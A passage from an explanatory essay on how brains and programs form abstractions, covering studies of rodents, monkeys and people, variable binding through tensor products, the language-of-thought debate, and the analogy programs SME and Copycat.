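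The network trains on many family trees, each with different people. Prediction errors slowly adjust W, which all the trees share, while each tree gets its own M. W ends up holding the structure and M the content, so the network transfers what it has learned by keeping W and refilling M. When it learns that Emily is Bob's daughter, it can work out that she is Cat's niece without being told. Whittington and colleagues illustrate how this reduces the steps needed with a small map whose 42 links can all be inferred after 18 steps. They also trained the network on ranked lists. After seeing a new list in which A ranks above B, B above C, and so on to E, it correctly gave B as the item three places above E.

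Those results come from simulations, but the model also makes a prediction about real cells. Networks trained on flat maps developed structural units that resembled grid cells and conjunctive units that resembled place cells. In the model, a place cell's preferred spot can move between rooms only to a place where its structural input is also active, such as another peak of the same grid. These moves had seemed random. Whittington and colleagues tested the prediction on existing recordings of both cell types in seven rats and four mice. They measured how strongly each grid cell fired at each place cell's preferred spot, and correlated these values between two environments. The correlations were 0.32 over 115 pairs of cells in the rats and 0.27 over 64 pairs in the mice, both significant, compared with 0.31 in the model. In another data set, from rodents rewarded every fourth lap of a track,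 hippocampal cells that preferred a certain lap tended to keep that preference when the track changed, as the model predicts.

The weak point is that the network is given the label "niece", which means the same thing in every tree. Someone facing an unfamiliar situation has to work out which relations in it correspond to ones they know. Analogy programs tackle this problem by mapping one structure onto another.

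### Mice and a loop of four goals

If brains keep structure apart from content in this way, some neurons should represent a position in a task, such as "second goal", whatever that goal is. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in mice. Thirteen mice collected water at four of the nine locations in a three-by-three maze. The water appeared in a fixed order, A, B, C, D and then A again. Each new task changed the four locations but kept the repeating order, and nine of the mice went through 40 tasks.

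When a mouse first finds D in a new task, it has never gone from D to A in that task, so it can know to return to A only if it has already learned that the sequence is a loop. Experienced mice took the shortest path from D back to A more often than chance, and more often than they returned to A too early from B or C. They showed no such preference in their early tasks. The result held after controlling for the distances involved and the animals' habits in the maze.

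The researchers then recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice during tasks 21 to 40. Of these neurons, 74% tracked progress towards the next goal. One neuron might fire just after a reward, another halfway to the next and a third just before it, wherever the goals were. The pattern stretched or shrank with the length of the journey, and it could not be explained by speed, elapsed time or distance.

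No neurons consistently represented "second goal" across tasks. Many cells fired most at one of the four stages in a given task, but only 24% kept that preference in the next task, close to the 25% expected by chance. When the mice repeated the same task later in the day, 78% kept it. At least in single cells, the coding of progress towards a goal carried over to new tasks, but the coding of position in the loop did not.

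El-Gaby and colleagues propose that each cell instead fires at a fixed lag, counted in goals, from a particular event. If the locations are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, a cell might fire one goal after a reward at location 1. When the goals are 1, 9, 5 and 7, it fires at 9, the second goal. When they are 4, 8, 1 and 3, it fires at 3, the fourth. The cell fires at a different place and stage in each task, but always one goal after location 1. Cells with the same starting event and different lags form a ring, which the researchers call a structured memory buffer. When the mouse reaches the starting event, activity enters the ring, then moves further round with each goal. After four goals, the activity returns to its starting point and biases the mouse to repeat the event. So when a mouse has just found D for the first time, the activity that entered a ring at A is about to complete its circuit.

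The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine links content to structure by storing new connections. In the ring model, a new task changes only which rings are active and in what order, while the length of each ring encodes the structure.

The recordings partly support this. When the researchers chose each cell's starting event using other tasks, 39% of stage-preferring cells kept their lag in a task left out of the fit, or 36% without the cells that fire at the event itself. Chance was again 25%, so the effect is real but doesn't account for most cells. Other findings are harder to explain without something like the rings. A cell's activity predicted whether the mouse would later return to the cell's starting event, often tens of seconds in advance, but only when measured at the moment the ring should have reached the cell. During sleep, cells close together on a ring tended to be active together, including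 cells on either side of the point where the loop closes. Two mice also learned loops of five goals, and their neurons kept tracking progress while the rings changed length to match. Nobody has yet switched a ring on or off to see whether the mouse changes course, which the researchers suggest as the next experiment.

### A schema in simulation

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) offers a different model of the same task. In active inference, an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and picks actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty or bring it to states it prefers. The simulated agent has two levels. The lower level represents the maze as 105 connected positions, learned in advance. The upper level holds a schema, a structure abstracted from experience, which here is the loop from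 A through D and back. The "grounding likelihood", a table of probabilities for where each abstract goal is, links the two levels.

In a new task, the agent keeps the schema and relearns only the table, essentially by counting. If it finds a reward at location 9 when the schema is at B, the probability of 9 in row B goes up. The next time B comes up in the schema, the lower level plans a route to 9.

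With a schema learned from random wandering in one task, agents performed near-optimally in 39 others. An agent without schemas that trained on 20 of the 40 tasks generalized poorly to the rest. One that trained on all 40 did as well on average as the agents with schemas, but failed to settle on a solution in three tasks. When two of the four goals shared a location, the schema needed two states for it, because the agent had to know where it had come from to decide where to go next. The model predicts that animals will also represent such a location in two ways.

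All these results come from simulation. The model is based on recordings by El-Gaby and colleagues, and the comparison with those recordings is only qualitative.

| | In the model (simulated) | In the mice (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress to the next goal | Tracks distance to the goal, rescaled for each journey | 74% of neurons, and distance does not explain it |
| Stage of the loop | One explicit state per goal, the same in every task | No neurons that keep their stage across tasks |
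| Fixed lag after an event | Follows from the planned sequence of goals and the table | 39% of stage-preferring cells, with chance at 25% |
| Effect of disrupting each part | Separate deficits in choosing goals, remapping and route-finding | Not tested |

The mismatch in the second row is the most serious, because the explicit goal states make the schema transferable. Van de Maele and colleagues acknowledge it, and note that other researchers have reported neurons in rhesus monkeys that represent goals the same way across tasks. They also concede that their progress signal reduces to distance. Speed is also hard to compare, because the agent had 10,000 steps per task, enough for about 300 perfect loops, whereas mice in the later tasks completed about 35. The model shows that a schema and a relearnable table are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that mice use them.

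### Monkeys that reuse parts of a task

A brain can also carry over the parts of a task and join them differently. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two macaques to categorize objects that varied in colour and shape, and to answer with an eye movement. The three tasks overlapped:

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked to answer |
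|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | upper left or lower right |
| C1 | colour | upper left or lower right |
| C2 | colour | upper right or lower left |

C1 thus combines the judgement from C2 with the responses from S1. Once a monkey was performing well, the task changed without warning. By the end of a block, the two monkeys were right on 77% to 92% of trials, depending on the task.

The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions, 480 of them in the lateral prefrontal cortex. As with CCGP, they trained decoders on one task and tested them on another. A decoder trained on prefrontal activity to tell red from green during C2 also worked during C1, and vice versa. The two tasks required different eye movements for the same colour, so the decoder was not simply detecting the movement. A decoder for the response also transferred between S1 and C1. The prefrontal cortex therefore represented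 colour in the same subspace in C1 and C2, and the response in the same subspace in S1 and C1. During C1, information appeared in the colour subspace about 60 milliseconds before it appeared in the response subspace, and its strength in the colour subspace predicted its strength in the response subspace on the same trial.

The shared colour code appeared mainly in the prefrontal cortex. It was weaker and later in three other regions and undetectable in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whereas a shared response code appeared in all five regions.

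The monkeys also seemed to strengthen or weaken the signals in these subspaces according to which task they thought they were doing. When a C1 block began and the last block with the same responses had been S1, they at first kept judging shape. Between trials 40 and 110, the accuracy of the colour decoder rose from 64% to 69%, while that of the shape decoder fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. These changes are small and only just significant. But the colour signal was also stronger when activity before the stimulus indicated C1 more clearly, which fits the idea that a belief about the task selects the subspaces. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that, in a task with pairs of tones, animals performed better when the medial prefrontal cortex used more similar subspaces to hold the memory at different stages of the task.

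The macaques had practised all three tasks for months, so these results don't show a brain assembling a new task from familiar parts. People can do that from instructions. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments in which volunteers received new combinations of familiar rules, stimuli and responses and answered correctly on the first trial. Decoders trained on scans of the lateral prefrontal cortex identified the components in both familiar and new combinations. Tafazoli and colleagues say it is still unknown whether sharing speeds up learning. The fourth combination, judging shape and answering at the upper right or lower left, could test this because the monkeys never did it. If the brain uses the shared subspaces to build tasks, the animals should learn that task much faster than one that needs a new judgement or a new response.

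## What neuroscience cannot yet explain about abstraction

The best-known gap in the neuroscience of abstraction is how neurons keep track of who does what. In a sentence such as "John loves Mary", either person could be the one who loves. The macaques that judged colour and shape had an easier task, because they had only one colour and one response to track on each trial, and each could have its own subspace. Neuroscientists also have little evidence on whether abstract patterns of activity cause behaviour, how a new abstraction forms, or how brains put one rule inside another.

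### Who loves whom

To represent "John loves Mary", the brain needs to tie each person to a role. This is called variable binding, and every rule requires it. Activating the patterns for all three words at once does not preserve the roles. Suppose a brain represents words by the firing rates of two neurons, with (2, 1) for John, (1, 3) for Mary and (4, 0) for "loves". The combined activity is (2, 1) + (4, 0) + (1, 3) = (7, 4) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". More neurons would not help, because a sum is the same in any order.

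One proposal is that the brain uses timing to bind things to their roles. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) illustrates this with a lion that is larger than a monkey. The cells for "lion" fire in step with the cells for "larger", and at a different moment the cells for "monkey" fire in step with the cells for "smaller". If the monkey is larger, the same cells fire and only their timing changes. *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026) uses such a scheme to run lambda calculus, a formal language for functions, on simulated neurons. In this model, two symbols are bound if they have the same position within two nested rhythms, one fast and one slow.

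The evidence from animals is mixed. In 1989 Charles Gray and colleagues reported that separate cells in cats' visual cortex fired in step when a single long bar swept past both, but not when two bars moved in opposite directions. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner found that synchrony in a motion area of the monkey brain did not depend on whether two overlapping patterns moved as one. Both experiments concern the parts of a visual scene. To support the proposal for relations, researchers would have to show that the cells for "lion" fire in step with different cells when the lion's role changes.

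Another proposal, which Paul Smolensky published in 1990, is the tensor product. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the steps. Each filler (here, a person) has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a matrix, written f ⊗ r, and the matrices for all the pairs are added:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

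Let the role "lover" be (1, 1) and the role "loved" be (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes:

```
John ⊗ lover      Mary ⊗ loved          T
   2   2             1  −1            3   1
   1   1      +      3  −3      =     4  −2
```

To find out who loves, the system multiplies each row of T by the vector for "lover", adds the products, and divides by that vector's squared length, which is 2. The first row gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2 and the second gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 1. The result, (2, 1), is John. The same steps with the vector for "loved", (1, −1), give (1, 3), which is Mary. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) calls this retrieval "unbinding". "Mary loves John" produces a different matrix, with rows (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the order is preserved. Retrieval is exact only if the role vectors are orthogonal. If "loved" were (1, 0), the calculation for "lover"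 would return (2.5, 2.5), which is John plus half of Mary.

The conjunctive code of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine is a tensor product, with positions as roles and people as fillers, and recordings from rats and mice modestly support the model's prediction about place cells. Nonlinear mixing, which is common in the prefrontal cortex, also supplies the multiplication that tensor products need. But recordings of cells that respond to conjunctions show at most that the brain forms these products, not that it unbinds them.

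A third proposal gives each role its own subspace. In the simplest case, neurons 1 and 2 represent the lover and neurons 3 and 4 the loved. If John is (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3), then "John loves Mary" is (2, 1, 1, 3) and "Mary loves John" is (1, 3, 2, 1). This is mathematically a tensor product with role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two proposals are more similar than they look. The main difference is that under this one, an experimenter would expect to find separate directions for each role instead of cells for particular conjunctions.

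This proposal has the most direct evidence. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people reading sentences in which the same nouns swapped roles. One patch of the left temporal lobe carried information about who acted, and a neighbouring patch carried information about who was acted upon. In 2022 Yang Xie and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys remembering sequences of locations, and found a nearly separate subspace for each place in the sequence. The human hippocampus seems to do something similar for moving agents. In the chase game, the player's map was largely separate from the maps of the prey, and Chericoni and colleagues found that it was also largely separate from the predator's map.

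If the brain represents roles in separate subspaces, it must still recognize that John the lover and John the loved are the same man. The separate maps in the chase game were only partly related. No experiment has yet recorded many single neurons while the same individuals swap roles in a relation, including pairs the subject has never met. In such an experiment, synchrony predicts that the same cells would fire with new timing, whereas the other two proposals predict a new pattern of firing rates.

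Damage to the hippocampus provides some evidence about where binding happens, but not how. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) cites studies in which patients with such damage had trouble working out whom a pronoun referred to. This fits the finding that cells that respond to a noun become active again when a pronoun refers to it, but it is compatible with all three proposals.

### Correlations from unusual subjects

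The equivalent of activation patching in the hidden-context experiment would be to push the monkeys' neural activity along the context direction, leave the image directions unchanged, and check whether the animals change their response to an image they have not yet seen in that context. If they did, the geometry would be a cause of the inference. The experiment would require control over many individual neurons at once. In 2019, two research teams used light to stimulate small groups of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and the mice responded as if they had seen a particular striped pattern. A striped pattern is far simpler than a hidden context, but these results show that the approach is feasible.

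Single-neuron recordings in people cover the hippocampus and its surroundings well but much of the brain poorly, because surgeons choose the sites to trace seizures. Courellis and colleagues found an abstract context code only in the hippocampus, but they could compare it only with the other areas that had electrodes. Each person also provides few cells, about 35 on average in the chase game. Researchers usually analyse cells from many patients as one population, which could hide differences in how individuals solve a task.

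Experimenters can choose where to record in laboratory animals, but the animals often train for months on one family of tasks. Training alone produced an abstract geometry in the artificial network that sorted digits. Long training might do the same in a monkey, and the geometry would then reflect the training more than any general ability to abstract. Recordings from the first hours of an unfamiliar task would help to separate the effects of training from that general ability.

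### Where new abstractions come from

Psychologists, following Jean Piaget, distinguish between assimilation, which is fitting a new experience into an existing schema, and accommodation, which is changing the schema or making a new one. Most of the neural evidence concerns assimilation. Van de Maele and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that had learned a set of associations could add a new one after a single episode. The mice in the maze had also learned that the four goals formed a loop before the researchers recorded from their frontal cortex.

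Van de Maele and colleagues write that the mechanisms by which schemas form "remain elusive". One version of their simulated agent learns the loop as it goes. Another can start a new mapping from goals to places when none of its stored ones seems to fit the maze. But their examples involve learning and reusing a single schema, which leaves open when a brain should abandon a schema and what it should build instead.

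Evidence from the patients who worked out a hidden context comes closest to filling this gap, because the abstract code appeared along with the inference. But they were adults who had surely met situations in which the rules change without notice, so they may have applied an old idea to new pictures. To show that an abstraction is new, researchers would need to establish that the subject lacked it, then record from the same cells until it appeared. Infants would be natural subjects, but researchers don't implant electrodes in healthy infants, and even the behavioural evidence that infants learn the ABB rule is weak.

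### Rules about rules

People can also treat a whole relation as one item in a larger relation. In "Anna believes that John loves Mary", what Anna believes is itself a relation with two roles. Similarly, a rule can apply to another rule, as when a child learns to do the opposite of whatever the last rule required.

Tensor products can represent such nesting, but their size grows quickly with each level. The matrix for "John loves Mary" has 2 × 2 = 4 numbers, and binding it to the role "believed" takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If every vector has n numbers, k levels require nᵏ. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) repeats a 2001 estimate by Gary Marcus, who led the 1999 infant experiments, that five levels would need about ten million nodes, which corresponds to vectors of about 25 numbers. A human brain has enough neurons for this, with tens of billions, but Marcus judged it "not impossible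 but not terribly plausible either". Engineers have since devised codes that stay the same size at any depth, but collisions between stored items limit how much one code can hold.

The other proposals have difficulties with nesting too. Synchrony needs a separate moment for each binding, and each cycle of a brain rhythm has room for only a few. If the brain used subspaces, it would need a new one for every position in every nested structure, or a way to reuse them.

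There is very little neural evidence on how the brain applies one rule to another. The monkeys' task offers a mild example, since the hidden context determined which set of responses applied, but the monkeys could also have answered correctly by memorizing the response to each of the eight pairs of context and image. A proper test would have subjects apply one rule to another in combinations they have never practised, and record how the neural activity for the inner rule changes when it becomes part of the outer one.

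### A language of thought

Symbolic computer languages handle binding and nesting easily, which is one reason to suspect that brains use something like them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed this idea in 1975 as the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking combines mental symbols according to rules, much as a language combines words. In 2022 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed that humans have several such internal languages, for domains such as geometry and music, and that these set us apart from other animals. Part of their evidence is that people remember a sequence or shape more easily if it has a short description in the proposed language.

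Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, make a broader case from perception, infants, animals and automatic judgements in adults. They list six properties of a language of thought:

- It has discrete parts, so that "square" can be removed from "pink square object" without disturbing "pink".
- Roles and fillers are independent, so that John is the same symbol whether he loves or is loved.
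- Predicates apply to arguments, as in "Mary is tall", to form something true or false.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Its representations are available for automatic inference.
- Its symbols can stand for abstract categories, such as "bottle", without any particular shape or colour.

They claim that the six properties tend to occur together, so evidence of one makes the others more likely, but they do not require a system to have all six. They also accept that minds use images, maps and other formats alongside symbols.

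In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) replies that people behave less like symbol systems than this suggests. In a nonlinguistic task, about 40% of participants failed to discover a category based on who acted and who was acted upon. Those who did discover it extended it more readily to typical actors, as if some actors were better examples of an agent than others. Children under about five struggle to learn categories defined by even simple logical rules, and adults find the exclusive OR notoriously hard. In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Carey (2023) accepts that some thought without language has some of the six properties, but finds no good evidence that animals or infants reason "A or B, not A, therefore B". This weakens the claim that the six properties occur together.

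A distributed code would explain why the exclusive OR is difficult, because a square arrangement of neural activity cannot support it unless nonlinear mixing moves the corners out of the plane. A symbolic account can also explain the difficulty, because the exclusive OR takes longer to express with "and", "or" and "not" than most simple rules do. Behavioural evidence alone will probably not show which explanation is right.

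Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products only simulate symbolic combination, because the original patterns do not survive in the result. In the example above, the pattern (2, 1) appears nowhere in T, although the system can recover it exactly. Lupyan replies that people may only simulate symbolic combination too. Whether recoverable symbols count as symbols is partly a matter of definition, but experiments can test whether the brain uses the same pattern for John in both roles. In the chase game, the position code reversed for the second prey, so it was neither a fully reusable symbol nor an unrelated code, though positions on a screen may not be a fair test of thought.

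The symbolic and distributed accounts may also describe different levels. The first could be right about the procedure and the second about the hardware, just as a program's variables are voltages in a chip. Hartshorne, a psychologist at Boston College, takes a different middle position, that language-like representations are part of the answer but make sense only together with the other parts. On either view, researchers still need to show how neurons carry out the procedure.

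### Thinking without the language network

If there is a language of thought, it does not seem to be English or any other spoken language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review evidence for this in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what others believe. Brain scans also show that a set of areas in the left hemisphere responds to spoken, written and signed language, but hardly at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code.

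Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested the kind of reasoning closest to abstraction. Participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to infer the rule, such as "reverse the numbers" or "add 2 to every number". The language areas responded detectably more to inferring a rule than to applying one, but the difference was less than a quarter of that between their responses to sentences and to nonsense words. The task instead engaged the multiple demand network, frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Judging harder syllogisms engaged neither network more strongly than judging easier ones, but it did engage other frontal and parietal areas.

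Two patients with severe aphasia also took part. Both had great difficulty using grammar to tell who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". But they could still infer rules that apply to any list of numbers. One inferred 39 of 40 rules and the other 19 of 25, about as well as people without brain damage. They also scored around two standard deviations above the average for their age on a test of visual patterns.

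Critics reply that reasoning suffers in people with aphasia or delayed language, as *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia or language delay* reports. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas with different functions, so a patient who loses one ability and keeps the other is more informative than one who loses both. This is reasonable, although it relies heavily on two people. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, argues that supposedly non-verbal tests, such as arranging pictures into a story, can involve linguistic processes. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas do respond when people judge the meaning of pictured events. Fedorenko and colleagues' description of these areas as largely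 silent during thought is therefore too strong for events, but the conclusion that thought does not require them still holds.

Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, objects that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language" or "thought", and doubts that anyone can infer the purpose of language from the location of brain activity. By "language" he means an internal operation that combines symbols into structures, whether or not anyone speaks them. Scans of the areas that process words and sentences cannot rule out such an operation elsewhere in the brain. But this view is hard to distinguish from a language of thought, which Fedorenko and colleagues leave open. They list whether thought uses symbols and how abstract representations arise from neurons as unanswered questions.

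The evidence also concerns adult brains. Fedorenko and colleagues mention studies in which children or other primates did better on relational tasks after learning a word or symbol for "same". They note that some deaf children who grow up with little access to language still learn mathematics and reason about relations, though some of their reasoning develops late. Language may therefore help people acquire new abstractions even if they do not think in language when they use them.

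### Wiring diagrams and a games chip

Maps of the connections between neurons do not settle the questions that recordings leave open. Biologists have had a complete map for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing roughly half a billion synapses, and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. None of these maps was made to study an animal applying an abstract rule, though that is only one reason they fall short.

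Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which the researchers treated as the chip's "behaviours".

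Grouping transistors by their connections produced several apparent types, although the chip physically has only one. Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 made no difference, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 were each needed for only some of the games. Transistors carry out simple steps such as adding two digits, which different games happen to use differently, so it would be naive to conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

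Some transistors also seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five the researchers singled out was directly involved in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation, so synchrony in the brain is not by itself proof of binding. A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors in a few dimensions picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. It did not show how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which an explanation of a processor has to include.

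Brains differ from processors, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too much from their results. They recorded the chip only while it started up three games, and they say the lesions might have been more informative if the tasks had isolated a single operation. Experiments on abstraction are more careful because they hold everything constant except the variable of interest. Still, the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. It has far fewer parts, it is deterministic, and the researchers had complete data and could change anything. They also knew in advance what each transistor does with its inputs, while a wiring diagram of a brain doesn't include this information for neurons.

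### Whether engineers need the brain's answer

The simulated chip ran its games even though none of the analyses explained how it worked. In principle, engineers could likewise copy a brain without understanding how it abstracts. But they would need to know the wiring and the exact behaviour of every neuron and synapse, and nobody has that information for a human brain.

Most engineers don't intend to copy the brain. Ordinary computers have always solved binding by storing each item at a labelled address, and a program can put one rule inside another to any depth that its memory allows. Tensor products work on any chip, whether or not neurons use them. Networks can also learn some of these abilities through training, and researchers have found binding mechanisms inside trained language models. The brain's solution to binding and nesting would therefore be one option among several. It might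 be more efficient than the others or tolerate noise better, but engineers can start without it.

A programmer who stores John under "lover" has already decided that "lover" is a useful role. Getting a machine to find such roles by itself, from few examples and without a person choosing the task, is a much less settled problem. Knowing how children do it could help, but the formation of new abstractions is the part of abstraction that neuroscience currently explains least well.

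## Programs that find analogies

A person who compares an atom to the solar system has to work out that the nucleus plays the role of the sun, although the nucleus and the sun have little else in common. Programs that find analogies try to do the same with descriptions of two situations, working out which item in one corresponds to which item in the other.

Two situations are analogous when their relations match, whatever the objects are. In *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, the psychologist Keith Holyoak illustrates this with a proverb in which two dogs fight over a bone and a third runs away with it. Something similar happens when two companies weaken each other in a fight for customers and a rival overtakes both. The pattern these situations share is an abstraction, which is why many researchers treat analogy as the core of abstract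 thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined a concept as "a package of analogies". *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) repeats Hofstadter's example of the letter A, which people recognize in many typefaces although the shapes share no single reliable feature, not even a crossbar.

Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that people also align relations when they judge ordinary similarity. Holyoak adds that scores on analogy tests correlate unusually strongly with scores on other tests of ability. This suggests that analogy draws on something general, but it doesn't show that analogy is the source of the other abilities. The case for analogy is stronger for relations and structures than for simple categories, because a system can learn simple categories from attributes alone.

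### The solar system and the atom

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, states which correspondences people prefer. They map relations and ignore attributes such as "yellow", and they favour relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program, usually known as SME. One of their examples gives it these two descriptions:

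```
Solar system
  cause( and( greater(mass(sun), mass(planet)), attracts(sun, planet) ),
         revolve(planet, sun) )
  cause( gravity(mass(sun), mass(planet)), attracts(sun, planet) )
  greater(temperature(sun), temperature(planet))

Atom
  cause( opposite-sign(charge(nucleus), charge(electron)),
         attracts(nucleus, electron) )
  greater(mass(nucleus), mass(electron))
  revolve(electron, nucleus)
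```

The program begins with local matches. Two relations can match only if they have the same name, so "attracts" pairs with "attracts". Quantities can match even if their names differ, so the sun's temperature can pair with the mass of the nucleus if both come first in matched "greater" relations. Objects match only through their roles, so the sun is a possible match for the nucleus because both come first in "attracts".

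Two consistency rules then limit how these matches can combine. The one-to-one rule allows each item only one partner, and the support rule allows two relations to match only if the things they relate also match. The support rule prevents the two statements about what causes the attraction from matching, because "gravity" has no counterpart in the atom. The one-to-one rule forces a choice between the sun's greater mass and its higher temperature, because the atom's description contains only one "greater" relation.

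SME combines the surviving matches into sets that are as large as possible. Here it finds three:

| Object pairs | What corresponds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| sun–nucleus, planet–electron | difference in mass, attraction, revolution | 6.03 |
| sun–nucleus, planet–electron | difference in temperature with difference in mass | 4.04 |
| sun–electron, planet–nucleus | individual masses only | 1.87 |

The scores reflect the preference for connected systems, which Gentner calls systematicity. A match between two relations with the same name might start with a support of 0.5. It then passes 80% of its support down to the matches between the things it relates. If a match has support e of its own and lies beneath one with support p, its total is

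s = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − 0.8p)

With e and p both at 0.5, s is 0.7. Matches inside a deep structure therefore gain support from the matches above them, and a mapping's score is the sum of the scores of all its matches. The temperature mapping scores lower partly because temperature and mass are different quantities. More importantly, nothing in the description connects the sun's temperature to anything else, whereas one "cause" statement connects the difference in mass to the attraction and the revolution.

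The atom's description lacks that "cause" statement, so SME copies it across, replacing the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The result is a guess that the difference in mass and the attraction together cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus. Under the rule as Falkenhainer and colleagues state it, SME would also infer that gravity causes the attraction within the atom, although the atom's description attributes it to opposite charges. SME leaves checking its inferences to other programs.

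The researchers also compared SME with people on five sets of stories. In one set, a hawk gives a hunter some feathers and he promises never to attack her again. People judged this story a sounder analogy to one about a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour than to one about an eagle killed by a sportsman. SME also scored the country story higher, at 22.4 against 16.8. But people are more often reminded of a story by one that resembles it on the surface. With rules that counted only surface matches, SME scored the eagle story higher, at 7.7 against 6.4. This second result is weaker evidence, because SME only measured how much two stories overlapped and did not search a memory for the hawk story.

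### Copycat and the end of the alphabet

Hofstadter designed letter-string problems to isolate the moment when a person has to see a situation differently. In one, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to change "xyz" in the same way. The usual rule, to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, fails because nothing comes after z. Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program, Copycat, to solve such problems. Many people answer "xya", but Copycat cannot, because its designers kept its alphabet from looping back to a after z to force the impasse.

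Hofstadter and Mitchell's *The Copycat Project* describes how the program builds its own description of the strings in a workspace that at first contains only the letters, with labels for those at either end of a string. Its permanent knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts, such as the individual letters, "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can replace the other. Such a replacement is called a slippage. Some links have a label that is itself a concept. "Opposite", for example, labels the links between leftmost and rightmost, between successor and predecessor, and between first and last in the alphabet. When "opposite" becomes active, all these links shorten.

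The program runs small pieces of code called codelets, without a central controller. Some codelets inspect a possible structure, such as a link between x and y, and estimate how promising it is. Others build or destroy structures. Each codelet in the pool has an urgency value, and the program picks the next one to run at random, with better odds for the more urgent.

A number called the temperature controls how random the program's choices are. If one letter is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to attend to it at a medium temperature. At a high temperature the odds are nearly even, and at a low temperature they are much higher than two to one. The temperature is high when the workspace contains little coherent structure. It falls as compatible structures accumulate and rises when they break up, so the program explores widely at first and then narrows its search.

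On "xyz", a successful run goes roughly as follows:

1. Codelets link the letters of each string in alphabetical order and match the strings from left to right, a with x and c with z.
2. Others describe the change to "abd" as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". This fails for z.
3. The failure pushes the temperature up, so established matches become easier to break. Codelets may now notice that z is the last letter of the alphabet and a is the first.
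4. A match between a and z requires two slippages, from first to last and from leftmost to rightmost. These activate "opposite", which brings "successor" and "predecessor" closer together.
5. A match between c and x now fits well. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is "wyz".

According to Mitchell, many people regard "wyz" as insightful even if they didn't think of it themselves. Copycat finds it on some runs and gives simpler answers, such as "xyd", on others.

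Because the program makes many random choices, its behaviour becomes clear only over many runs. Mitchell reports 1,000 runs on another problem with an obvious answer and a deeper one, in which "abc" becomes "abd" and the program must change "mrrjjj" in the same way. Copycat answered "mrrkkk" 705 times, treating the three j's as a unit. It gave the deeper answer, "mrrjjjj", only 42 times. That answer depends on recognising that the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3, so the last length should become 4. The remaining 253 runs gave other answers, including, very rarely, "mrrddd".

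The final temperature averaged 43 for "mrrkkk" and 21 for "mrrjjjj", so by the program's own measure the rarer answer had the more coherent structure. Hofstadter and Mitchell had introduced temperature to control randomness, and only later realized that it could also rate answers. The counts show which answers are obvious to Copycat. Whether they match what people find obvious depends on how well the designers chose the program's biases.

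### Who supplied the abstractions

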